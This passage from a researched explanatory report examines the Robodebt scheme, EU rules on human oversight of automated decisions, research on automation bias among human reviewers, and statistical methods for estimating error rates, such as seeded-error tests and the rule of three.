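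Doubts were therefore common, but they rarely reached anyone able and willing to stop the Robodebt scheme. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, or NACC (2026), investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was a general manager at Human Services who, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission. The other was a deputy secretary at Social Services who, according to the NACC's deputy commissioner, quoted by SBS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the investigator of complaints about government, in 2017.

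These findings show that at least some of the people running Robodebt knew what was wrong, so over-trust does not fully explain the scheme. But deception by a few people can cause many others to over-trust a system. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's debts were accurate given the information available, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. The tribunal's decisions conflicted with his report, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made it easier for the department to treat each one as an isolated case.

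Ministers also encouraged people to see complaints as attempts to avoid paying. They promoted the scheme alongside a crackdown on welfare fraud, and said they were recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. The commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule.

The scheme also cost more than it saved. In the Department of Social Services' transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister reads out the commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind back. The net cost after savings was about A$565 million, which implies savings of roughly A$406 million. The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

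Compensation took longer. A first class action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, and SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants.

Several of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) would make it harder to commit to a system before testing it. Under these, departments would document the assumptions behind projected savings and give them to the finance department to check. They would also consult frontline staff while designing a programme, and publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, doubted that any such change could achieve much unless the government wanted it to work.

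### A faulty program and an unsound rule

Horizon and Robodebt both produced debts that people didn't owe. Horizon had bugs that made it record losses that had not occurred. Robodebt's main defect was the averaging rule, which would have given wrong answers even if the software had no bugs.

In a simplified example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she owes nothing. But her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. She therefore appears to have earned A$400 over the limit in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming. The software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600, and the penalty adds A$260.

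Every step of this arithmetic is correct. Verification would find no error because the specification required averaging. Validation would compare the debt with what she actually earned in each fortnight, which is what Australian law required. For people with uneven earnings, the machine error rate, *e*, would be zero under verification and very high under validation. An expert who reported to the commission notes in an Austaxpolicy article that averaging suits people with stable earnings but works especially poorly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

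Robodebt also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Programmers could have fixed these faults without changing the averaging.

Finding the two kinds of defect takes different skills. Horizon's errors appeared intermittently, so somebody had to collect reports from many branches and look for a technical cause. A lawyer could find the problem with averaging by reading the benefits legislation, as the Social Services lawyers did in 2014, before the online system existed.

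Adding a person to the process doesn't fix an unsound rule if that person has to apply it. In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a manual version of Robodebt, its welfare debt recovery scheme. When a recipient didn't respond, staff still relied on the employer's income figure to raise a debt.

### The human reviewer in European law

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main protection against automated error. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does so for uses it classes as high-risk, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and whether to reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

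Article 14 also explicitly mentions automation bias, and requires developers to provide the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of it. For remote biometric identification, which includes some kinds of facial recognition, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another part of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

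The two-person rule changes what happens before a decision. The duty to help overseers remain aware of automation bias is weaker, because knowing about the bias doesn't give a caseworker more time to check claims. Article 14 also sets no maximum for *a*. If an office's trained overseers had an override button but let nine errors in ten through, it would be unclear whether their oversight was "effective" in the Act's sense.

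These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

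The Act would probably not have covered Horizon or Robodebt, even if they had operated in the EU while it was in force. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which seems to describe both Horizon's accounting program and Robodebt's averaging formula. A public body could therefore avoid the Act's oversight duties by using a simpler system.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

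On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited how companies can avoid the restrictions on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The case concerned a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, neither company would be answerable under Article 22, because the lender did not produce the score and the scoring company did not refuse the loan.

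Under the ruling, what matters is how people use a score rather than who formally makes the decision. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that caseworkers at the benefits office almost always follow could count as the decision. This extends the judgment, which concerned a score passed from one company to another. The court also left open how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high acceptance rate would be relevant evidence but not proof, since Marta, who caught every error, had the same rate as Paul.

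### Can requiring a reviewer make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can lead institutions to over-trust a system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. Some prohibit or restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green's first objection is that the available evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of a system's advice and often override it when it is right.

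His second objection is that lawmakers who believe a reviewer will catch the errors may permit a system they would otherwise reject. The reviewer then makes a flawed system seem acceptable without making it work better. She may also take the blame for its errors, although other people chose the system and decided how much time she would have. Robodebt's designers wanted as few reviewers as possible, but the Ombudsman's 2017 report had a similar effect, because ministers used this outside check on the scheme as a whole to defend it.

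Reviewers do sometimes correct errors, and removing reviewers would lose those corrections. A detective's review of the casino footage helped clear Jason Killinger in Reno. The Australian officers who used to check mismatches could find that no debt existed before anyone demanded money. Tribunal members later set aside Robodebt debts that the department had defended. The next section describes field studies in which reviewers also rejected wrong advice.

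These reviewers all had access to something other than the system's output, and permission to act on it. The detective had the footage, the officers could get details from employers, and the tribunal members could ask whether averaging proved anything. A caseworker with one minute per claim has little besides the recommendation. Green's evidence therefore counts most strongly against rules that require a reviewer without addressing her working conditions.

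Correcting individual cases does not change the rule behind them unless someone with authority over the rule has to respond. The tribunal could help only people who understood their debts well enough to appeal, and the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

Green would require the main check before a public body adopts an algorithm. The body would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that people can carry out any oversight it plans. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the case. This would place the burden of proof on the institution instead of the person it makes a decision about. It would also take time and money, and an agency could still present its evidence selectively, as officials did in the Robodebt submission to Cabinet. But the benefits office would at least have to measure *a* under working conditions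 before it counted its savings, and would find that caseworkers with a minute for each claim let most of the errors through.

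## Can the risk be estimated in general?

If the benefits office could take a figure for *a*, the share of wrong recommendations its caseworkers let through, from published research, it would not have to measure it. Doctors use published figures in a similar way when they tell a patient how often an operation fails.

There is a good argument for trying to estimate the risk in general. For more than thirty years, researchers have observed pilots, nurses, radiologists and students following wrong automated advice. Because such different people make the same mistake with different machines, the cause is probably something general about how people use advice, and it is likely to affect new systems too. Some researchers have also combined the results of separate experiments into a single estimate.

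### Where the 26% comes from

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies and reported that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Goddard describes the method in her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). She began with 13,821 papers and kept 74, most of them about healthcare or aviation.

The 26% comes from only four of the studies. Goddard chose healthcare studies with high quality scores and similar methods. Three tested how well people read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug orders. Each study compared people who saw wrong computer output with people who saw none. The nurses in the comparison group worked from handwritten orders.

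People made the wrong decision in 172 of 407 cases (42%) without computer output and in 231 of 427 (54%) with wrong output. The difference is 12 percentage points, and the relative increase is 26% after weighting the four studies. On these figures, nearly four in five of those wrong decisions with wrong output would have happened without the software, perhaps because many of the cases were hard.

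The 26% is a relative increase, not the share of people who follow bad advice. The closest figure to *a* in these experiments is the 54%, which ranged from 40% in one study to 87% in another. The relative increase varied less between studies. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 11% to 44%, and I², an estimate of how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 0%. But Goddard had picked the studies for their similarity, and I² is unreliable with only four. She also had too few to check for publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

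### Results from 4% to 80%

The other results in Goddard's review vary much more. In four studies of similar design, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting software. One aviation study found a 55% rate of omission errors and no commission errors, while two others found more commission errors than omission errors. Some studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images found no automation bias, although it could have occurred.

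Newer studies vary at least as much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates.

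*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants used three features of an aircraft's shape to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

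In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their three experiments, 1,372 people took an adapted version of a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers, and they could consult a chatbot if they wished. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where both researchers work, that participants consulted it over half the time.

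Only one of these newer studies looked at real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from a risk score. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been producing wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study what staff did when the score was wrong.

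| Study | People and task | Share of advice that was wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists rating mammograms | 12 of 40 suggestions | Right ratings, when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong | Least experienced: 80% and 20%. Most experienced: 82% and 46% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts estimating tumour cells | Depends on how large an error counts as wrong | Right first estimates that experts gave up for wrong advice | 7% |
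| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public identifying aircraft | About half, at random | Switches to a wrong answer, out of all easy trials with AI advice | Cadets 3.9%, public 9.0% |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people answering reasoning questions | The researchers controlled it | Wrong answers that people adopted once they had consulted the chatbot | About 80% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call workers screening reports about children | Some scores, often only slightly | Whether staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones | They did |

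### Percentages of different things

Much of this spread comes from what the researchers chose to count. Suppose a third caseworker at the benefits office, Ines, records her own decision on each of 100 claims before she sees the software's recommendation. The software is wrong on 10 of them. Ines had already made the same mistake on 4 of those 10. She was right on the other 6, but she switches to the software's answer on 3 of them after seeing it. She therefore accepts 7 of the 10 wrong recommendations.

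| What someone might count | Ines's figure | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions she gave up, out of all 100 claims | 3% | The cadets' 3.9% |
| Right decisions she gave up, out of the 10 wrong recommendations | 30% | None in the table above |
| Right decisions she gave up, out of the 6 she could have given up | 50% | None in the table above |
| Wrong recommendations she accepted, out of 10 (this is *a*) | 70% | The chatbot users' 80% |
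| Increase in her wrong decisions on those 10 claims, from 4 to 7 | 75% | Goddard's 26% |

All five figures describe the same person on the same day. An average of 3.9%, 7%, 26% and 80% would therefore have no meaning.

The West Point error rates depend heavily on which trials are counted. The 3.9% and 9.0% rates are based on every easy trial with AI advice, including trials where the advice was right and following it could not cause an error. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, about twice as high. Even these rates seem to include trials in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the advice could not have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

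The 80% from the chatbot experiments needs the opposite adjustment, because it covers only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. If they did so a little over half the time, they would have adopted closer to 45% of all the available wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted 93% of the chatbot's right answers, so they told right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance.

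The pathologists' 7% has a different weakness. An expert who estimates a percentage twice, two weeks apart, may well give two different figures even without advice, so the AI may not have caused every change from a right estimate to a wrong one.

### Why results differ

Differences in measurement don't explain all of the variation, because results also differ within single studies that use the same measure throughout. Comparisons within a study are better evidence about causes than comparisons between studies, which differ in many ways at once.

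Experience with the task usually reduces the risk. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study gave the right rating more than twice as often as the least experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a sharper contrast among nine people reading brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced group called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The very experienced group did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Those groups are tiny, but Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI.

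Experience does not guarantee protection, though, since even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked less closely at the images. Training in AI does not fully protect people either. Wrong advice misled AI-trained physicians in the Lahore trials, which are discussed in a later section. Familiarity with the software can have the opposite effect to familiarity with the task, as in a study cited by Goddard in which people who had used a system for longer monitored it less well.

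The best evidence that experts resist bad advice in their own work comes from Allegheny County. Call workers followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew what the caller had said, which was not in the administrative records the tool used. But many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, so following them might have done little harm. Staff could also have followed wrong scores less often than right ones and still followed many wrong ones.

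Experiments with doctors also suggest that under-reliance is sometimes the larger problem. *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's opinion and then made a final decision. Professionals who were right when the AI was wrong usually kept their answer. Overall, rejecting good advice was a more common mistake than accepting bad advice.

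Kahn and colleagues likewise report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where the person had already given the answer the AI then recommended, and so had nothing to change.

Clinicians do not always catch wrong advice in their ordinary work. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. Like the call workers, these clinicians had other evidence besides the computer's conclusion, in their case the ECG itself.

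Other evidence may therefore help only if it makes the machine's error easy to spot. Goddard describes a study in which people could easily dismiss the software's false alarms because these looked different from human mistakes. If the benefits software misreads an income figure that a tired caseworker would also misread, her review is much less likely to catch the error.

Having people judge a case before they see advice seems to reduce over-reliance, but the evidence is indirect. The cadets and the doctors in the six combined experiments answered before they saw any advice, and they were misled less often than the radiologists rating mammograms, who saw the suggestion from the start. One would expect this difference if people defend answers they have already given, but the tasks and measures also differed, and none of these studies varied the order to isolate its effect. An office that displays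 the recommendation next to the claim should at least be wary of applying figures from people who decided first.

Experiments also differ from real use in how often the system errs. Researchers need plenty of errors to count, so the advice was wrong 30% of the time in the mammogram study and about half the time at West Point. Few buyers would accept a system that was wrong that often. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, steady reliability made operators worse at detecting failures, so people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Experiments could then understate *a* while overstating the number of errors people encounter. This is hard to settle by comparing past studies because, as Goddard notes, very few of the healthcare studies stated how reliable their systems were.

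Difficulty has less consistent effects. Complex tasks and heavy workloads tended to increase reliance in the studies Goddard reviewed, but in one, people did better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely. Time pressure did not make the pathologists abandon correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

The evidence on stakes is similarly mixed. Two studies in Goddard's review found that making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. A third found no effect, although people who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, made fewer errors. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, money reduced but did not eliminate reliance on bad advice. Most of the experts in these studies knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. They may be more careful at work, or less careful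 because they are busier.

### From an average to a new system

Even if all researchers measured the same thing, an average would be a poor guide to a new system if settings differ a lot. Cabitza and colleagues come close to such uniform measurement. Their six experiments used the same procedure, and the simulated AI was right about 80% of the time in at least five of them. One of their measures is deference, the share of disagreements in which the professional changed the diagnosis to match the AI, whether the change was for the better or for the worse.

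Deference averaged 28%, but ranged from 13% among radiologists reading knee scans to 44% among orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays. I² was about 94%, so nearly all of this variation seems to reflect real differences between the settings. The orthopaedic specialists deferred this often even though the AI was less accurate than they were on average. Only seven of them took part, reading 12 X-rays each, so the 44% may partly reflect the small sample.

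The 95% confidence interval for the average was 22% to 33%. This interval describes only the uncertainty about the average across settings. Predicting the next hospital's figure requires a prediction interval, which also accounts for how much settings differ. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a prediction interval of about 7% to 49%. The same formula applied to Goddard's four studies gives an interval from a 5% decrease in the risk of a wrong decision to a 68% increase. That interval is so wide mainly because four studies provide little information about how settings vary.

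These calculations also depend on the new setting being similar to the old ones. A benefits office differs from a hospital, so it would first have to choose a reference class, the group of past cases on which to base its estimate. Its work resembles that in Allegheny County, where public employees made decisions about families and followed wrong scores less often. But those employees had spoken to callers, while the office's caseworkers have only a minute for each claim. They may be more like people answering puzzles with a chatbot, who adopted most of its wrong answers. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to very different estimates.

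A narrower class makes the past cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. There may be no published study of public employees who spend a minute checking each benefit recommendation. Published studies also often describe their tasks and users in too little detail to help with choosing a class. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of AI systems that assist people with data analysis. Even among studies where the AI suggested one option and the person decided, they found conflicting results on whether experts showed automation bias. They suspect that much of the conflict in this research arises because studies don't describe the tasks and users adequately.

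The 26% is also an increase over a rate the office doesn't know, which is how often caseworkers working without the software would make mistakes on the claims it gets wrong. If they would get 4 of those 10 claims wrong, a 26% increase makes it about 5. If they would get 8 wrong, it makes slightly more than 10, which is impossible. To use the 26%, the office would have to test its caseworkers without the software, which is about as much work as measuring *a* directly.

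Even before the office has its own measurements, it can use a pooled result as a reason to reject any plan that assumes reviewers will catch every error, and to ask a vendor who makes that claim for evidence from similar users.

### How much the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that automation bias exists. In controlled experiments, people given wrong advice have done worse than people given none, and similar errors have appeared in medicine, aviation and everyday reasoning. Not every group is necessarily susceptible, and software can still do more good than harm. In one study that Goddard describes, using the system led clinicians to abandon right answers in 7% of cases, but the overall share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%.

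Claims about what makes the bias larger have weaker support. Researchers can randomly assign people extra work, as Beck and colleagues did, but they can't randomly assign experience, such as twenty years in radiology. Experienced people may therefore differ from beginners in other ways, and cadets may differ from the public in ways unrelated to their training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training made its students more discerning, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and they already identified aircraft more accurately in the practice rounds (77% right, compared with 52%). The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so neither seems to explain it fully. An office could reasonably use evidence like this to decide to check its newest caseworkers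 first, but not to calculate how many more errors they let through.

The evidence is weakest on how large the effect will be in a particular deployment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the studies showing harm from reliance do not establish how large or lasting that harm is. Medicine is one of the best-studied fields, so an office that decides benefit claims has even less evidence to use. It could not choose between values of 20% and 70% for *a* from the published results. If 10 in every 100 claims received a wrong recommendation, two wrong decisions would reach claimants at the lower value and seven at the higher.

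## How is the risk estimated for one particular system?

The benefits office can't get *a*, the rate at which wrong advice is accepted, from published research, so it has to measure the rate on its own claims and then work out how many people it affects.

Suppose the office handles 100,000 claims a year, and the developers have repaired enough faults to bring the machine error rate, *e*, down from 10% to 2%. The software now makes a wrong recommendation on 2,000 claims a year. If *a* is 70%, caseworkers catch 600 of these errors and let 1,400 through. For *N* cases:

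wrong decisions that pass review = *N* × *e* × *a* = 100,000 × 2% × 70% = 1,400

Caseworkers also add errors when they overturn correct recommendations. The software is right on 98,000 claims. If caseworkers overturn 0.5% of those, they add 490 wrong decisions, which brings the total to 1,890. Without review the total would be 2,000, so a year of review reduces it by only 110. If caseworkers overturned more than about 0.61% of the correct recommendations (600 out of 98,000), their review would do more harm than good. That threshold falls as the software improves, because caseworkers then have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations that they might overturn.

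The total also gives every wrong decision the same weight. To account for severity, the office can split the errors by type and multiply each count by the average harm. Suppose half of the 2,000 errors are wrong refusals and half are wrong grants, and caseworkers accept 80% of the wrong refusals and 60% of the wrong grants. Caseworkers then let through 800 wrong refusals and 600 wrong grants. If a wrong refusal costs a claimant £3,000 on average and a wrong grant costs the office £1,000, the yearly harm is £3 million, and wrong refusals account for 80% of it. A few claimants may lose their homes even when the average harm is £3,000, so the office should count the most serious outcomes separately.

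### Hard cases defeat both the software and the reviewer

The formula works only if *a* is the rate at which caseworkers accept the errors the software makes. A general test of how careful caseworkers are doesn't measure this rate, because the software's errors are not spread evenly over the claims.

As before, employees make 80,000 of the claims and self-employed people make 20,000. Suppose the software gets 400 of the employees' claims and 1,600 of the self-employed people's claims wrong. Caseworkers also find irregular incomes hard to assess, so they accept 75% of the wrong recommendations on self-employed people's claims, compared with 50% on employees' claims. That makes 1,200 plus 200 wrong decisions a year, or 1,400 as above. Suppose the office then tests its caseworkers by planting errors in claims it picks at random. Four in five of the planted errors are in employees' claims, so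 caseworkers accept 55% of them overall. The office applies that rate to the software's 2,000 errors and expects 1,100 wrong decisions a year instead of 1,400.

Software engineers met the same problem when they had separate teams write several versions of one program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that experiments found the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input on which one version fails is probably difficult, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too. They were writing about programs, but their argument does not require the second checker to be a program. How far it applies to a given office has to be measured. Where the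 software's errors look unlike human mistakes, as in the false-alarm study that Goddard described, *a* would be lower than a general test suggests.

### Measuring both rates

To measure *e*, the office can have senior staff pick 1,000 claims at random and work out the right answer to each from the original documents. They should do this before seeing the software's recommendation, because auditors are as prone to automation bias as anyone else. If the software was wrong on 20 claims, the estimate of *e* is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate were 1.2%, an audit of this size would find 20 or more errors only about one time in forty, and if it were 3.1%, finding 20 or fewer would be about as rare.

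Sometimes the hardest part of estimating the risk is establishing what the right decision was. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that it needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, if a claimant doesn't contest a refusal, that doesn't show that the refusal was right. Salako and Muhammad also show that failure records that don't separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The office's auditors should therefore record wrong refusals and wrong grants separately from the start.

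To measure *a*, the office can run a seeded-error test, in which it adds recommendations it knows are wrong to the ordinary queue and counts how many the caseworkers accept. It intercepts these recommendations before any reaches a claimant. If caseworkers accept 35 out of 50, the estimate of *a* is 70%, with an interval of about 55% to 82%. The rate at which caseworkers overturn correct recommendations is easier to measure, because they reject only about 1,090 recommendations a year in this example and auditors can check a sample of those.

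Multiplying the low ends of the two estimates, and then the high ends, gives a crude range of roughly 660 to 2,540 wrong decisions a year. This range is wider than it needs to be, because both estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme. A standard approximation that allows for this gives about 870 to 2,240.

Most of that uncertainty comes from *e*, because the auditors found only 20 errors. If they checked 4,000 claims and found 80, the range would shrink to about 1,060 to 1,860. Seeding 200 errors instead of 50 would barely narrow the original range, to about 900 to 2,180. An office with spare staff time should therefore use it to audit more claims first, unless it has reason to think its seeded errors are unrealistic.

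### What seeded errors miss

All these ranges account only for sampling error, so a badly designed seeded-error test can give a precise but wrong estimate.

Seeded errors can include only mistakes that the person planting them has thought of. Officials running Robodebt could have planted arithmetic errors in the files and found that staff caught them all, without learning that the averaging rule was unsound. An auditor who applied the same rule would also have missed the errors it caused.

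The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Each week the software gets about 40 of the office's roughly 2,000 claims wrong. If the office plants all 50 errors in one week, caseworkers meet more than twice as many errors as usual, which may keep them alert. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor a system less well when it is steadily reliable, so the office would do better to spread the errors over a year. Caseworkers may also read more carefully if they know that a test is running. And if only five caseworkers handle the 50 seeded errors, the interval of 55% to 82% is too narrow, because results from the same person are not independent.

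The office can also check the estimate from seeded errors against the 20 real errors found in the audit, because it has a record of what the caseworker did with each. If caseworkers accepted 14 of the 20, the estimate is again 70%. The interval is wider, at about 46% to 88%, but these are errors the system actually made. If caseworkers had accepted 19 of the 20 real errors but only 35 of the 50 seeded ones, the office should conclude that its seeded errors were too easy to spot and use the higher figure, 95%.

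### Breaking the estimate into steps

A single figure for *a* doesn't show the office where its review fails. Human reliability analysis, a family of engineering methods for estimating how often people make mistakes in a task, addresses this by splitting the task into steps and estimating the probability of error at each one.

To stop an error, a caseworker has to open the file, notice the error and override the software. Suppose she opens half of the files, notices 75% of the errors in the files she opens, and overrides the software on 80% of the errors she notices. She stops 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 30% of the errors, so *a* is 70%. If she had time to open every file and did everything else as before, she would stop 60%, and *a* would fall to 40%. If the office instead made overriding so easy that she acted on every error she noticed, *a* would fall only to 62.5%.

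Analysts often take such probabilities from published tables and adjust them for conditions such as time pressure. Like the pooled results on automation bias, these figures come from other people doing other tasks, so the office can use them to decide what to measure but should still check the result against its own audit. The probabilities also have to be conditional, because a caseworker who opens only the files that look odd will notice more errors per file than one who opens files at random.

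A bowtie diagram covers more of the process. Analysts put the unwanted event, such as "a caseworker approves a wrong refusal", in the middle. They draw its causes on the left, with the barriers that might prevent it, and its consequences on the right, with the barriers that might limit the harm. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) includes a bowtie diagram for software that advises clinicians, with preventive measures for the design stage and further measures for after deployment.

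For the benefits office, appeals belong on the right-hand side of the diagram. If one in ten of the 800 people with a wrong refusal appeals and wins, 720 wrong refusals remain. The diagram doesn't include such numbers, and Abdelwanis and colleagues leave measuring how well their measures work to future research. The diagram is most useful for finding barriers that are documented but not in place, or two barriers that depend on the same overworked person.

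### When nobody has seen a failure

An audit of 1,000 claims can miss rare failures. Suppose the auditors also look for cases where the software stops all of a claimant's benefits because it has wrongly matched her with someone who died. Even if they find none, the true rate may be above zero, because an audit of that size would usually miss a failure that affects one claim in 2,000.

If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, for samples of more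 than 30, as a reminder of what a complication rate of zero means. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't exclude a death rate of 3%, and the benefits office can't exclude a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 claimants a year.

The 300 is an upper limit, and people go wrong when they use it as an estimate. Suppose the auditors looked for three different rare errors and found none. Adding the three limits gives 900 cases a year, but applying the rule once to all three errors together gives 300. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using any other evidence about how likely the failure is.

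### 4,602 demands without a failure

For systems that protect people from serious accidents, 95% confidence in a limit of 0.3% is rarely enough. Engineers describe such a system by its probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as a nuclear reactor fault that requires a shutdown.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a standard result: if a system handles 4,602 demands without failing, one can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three, but with stricter numbers. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand would get through *n* demands with probability 0.999^*n*, which drops to 1% at *n* = 4,603. The figure of 4,602 matches a Bayesian calculation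 that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. A claim ten times as strong needs ten times the testing. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about 46,000 demands without failure for a claim of 1 in 10,000.

The result depends on three assumptions. Each kind of demand must be as common in the test as in real use, and the next section describes what happens when this isn't so. The outcome of one demand must not affect the next. Whoever judges the outcomes must also recognise every failure. If the judges miss half of them, 4,602 demands with no recorded failures support an upper limit of only 1 in 500 on the probability of failure.

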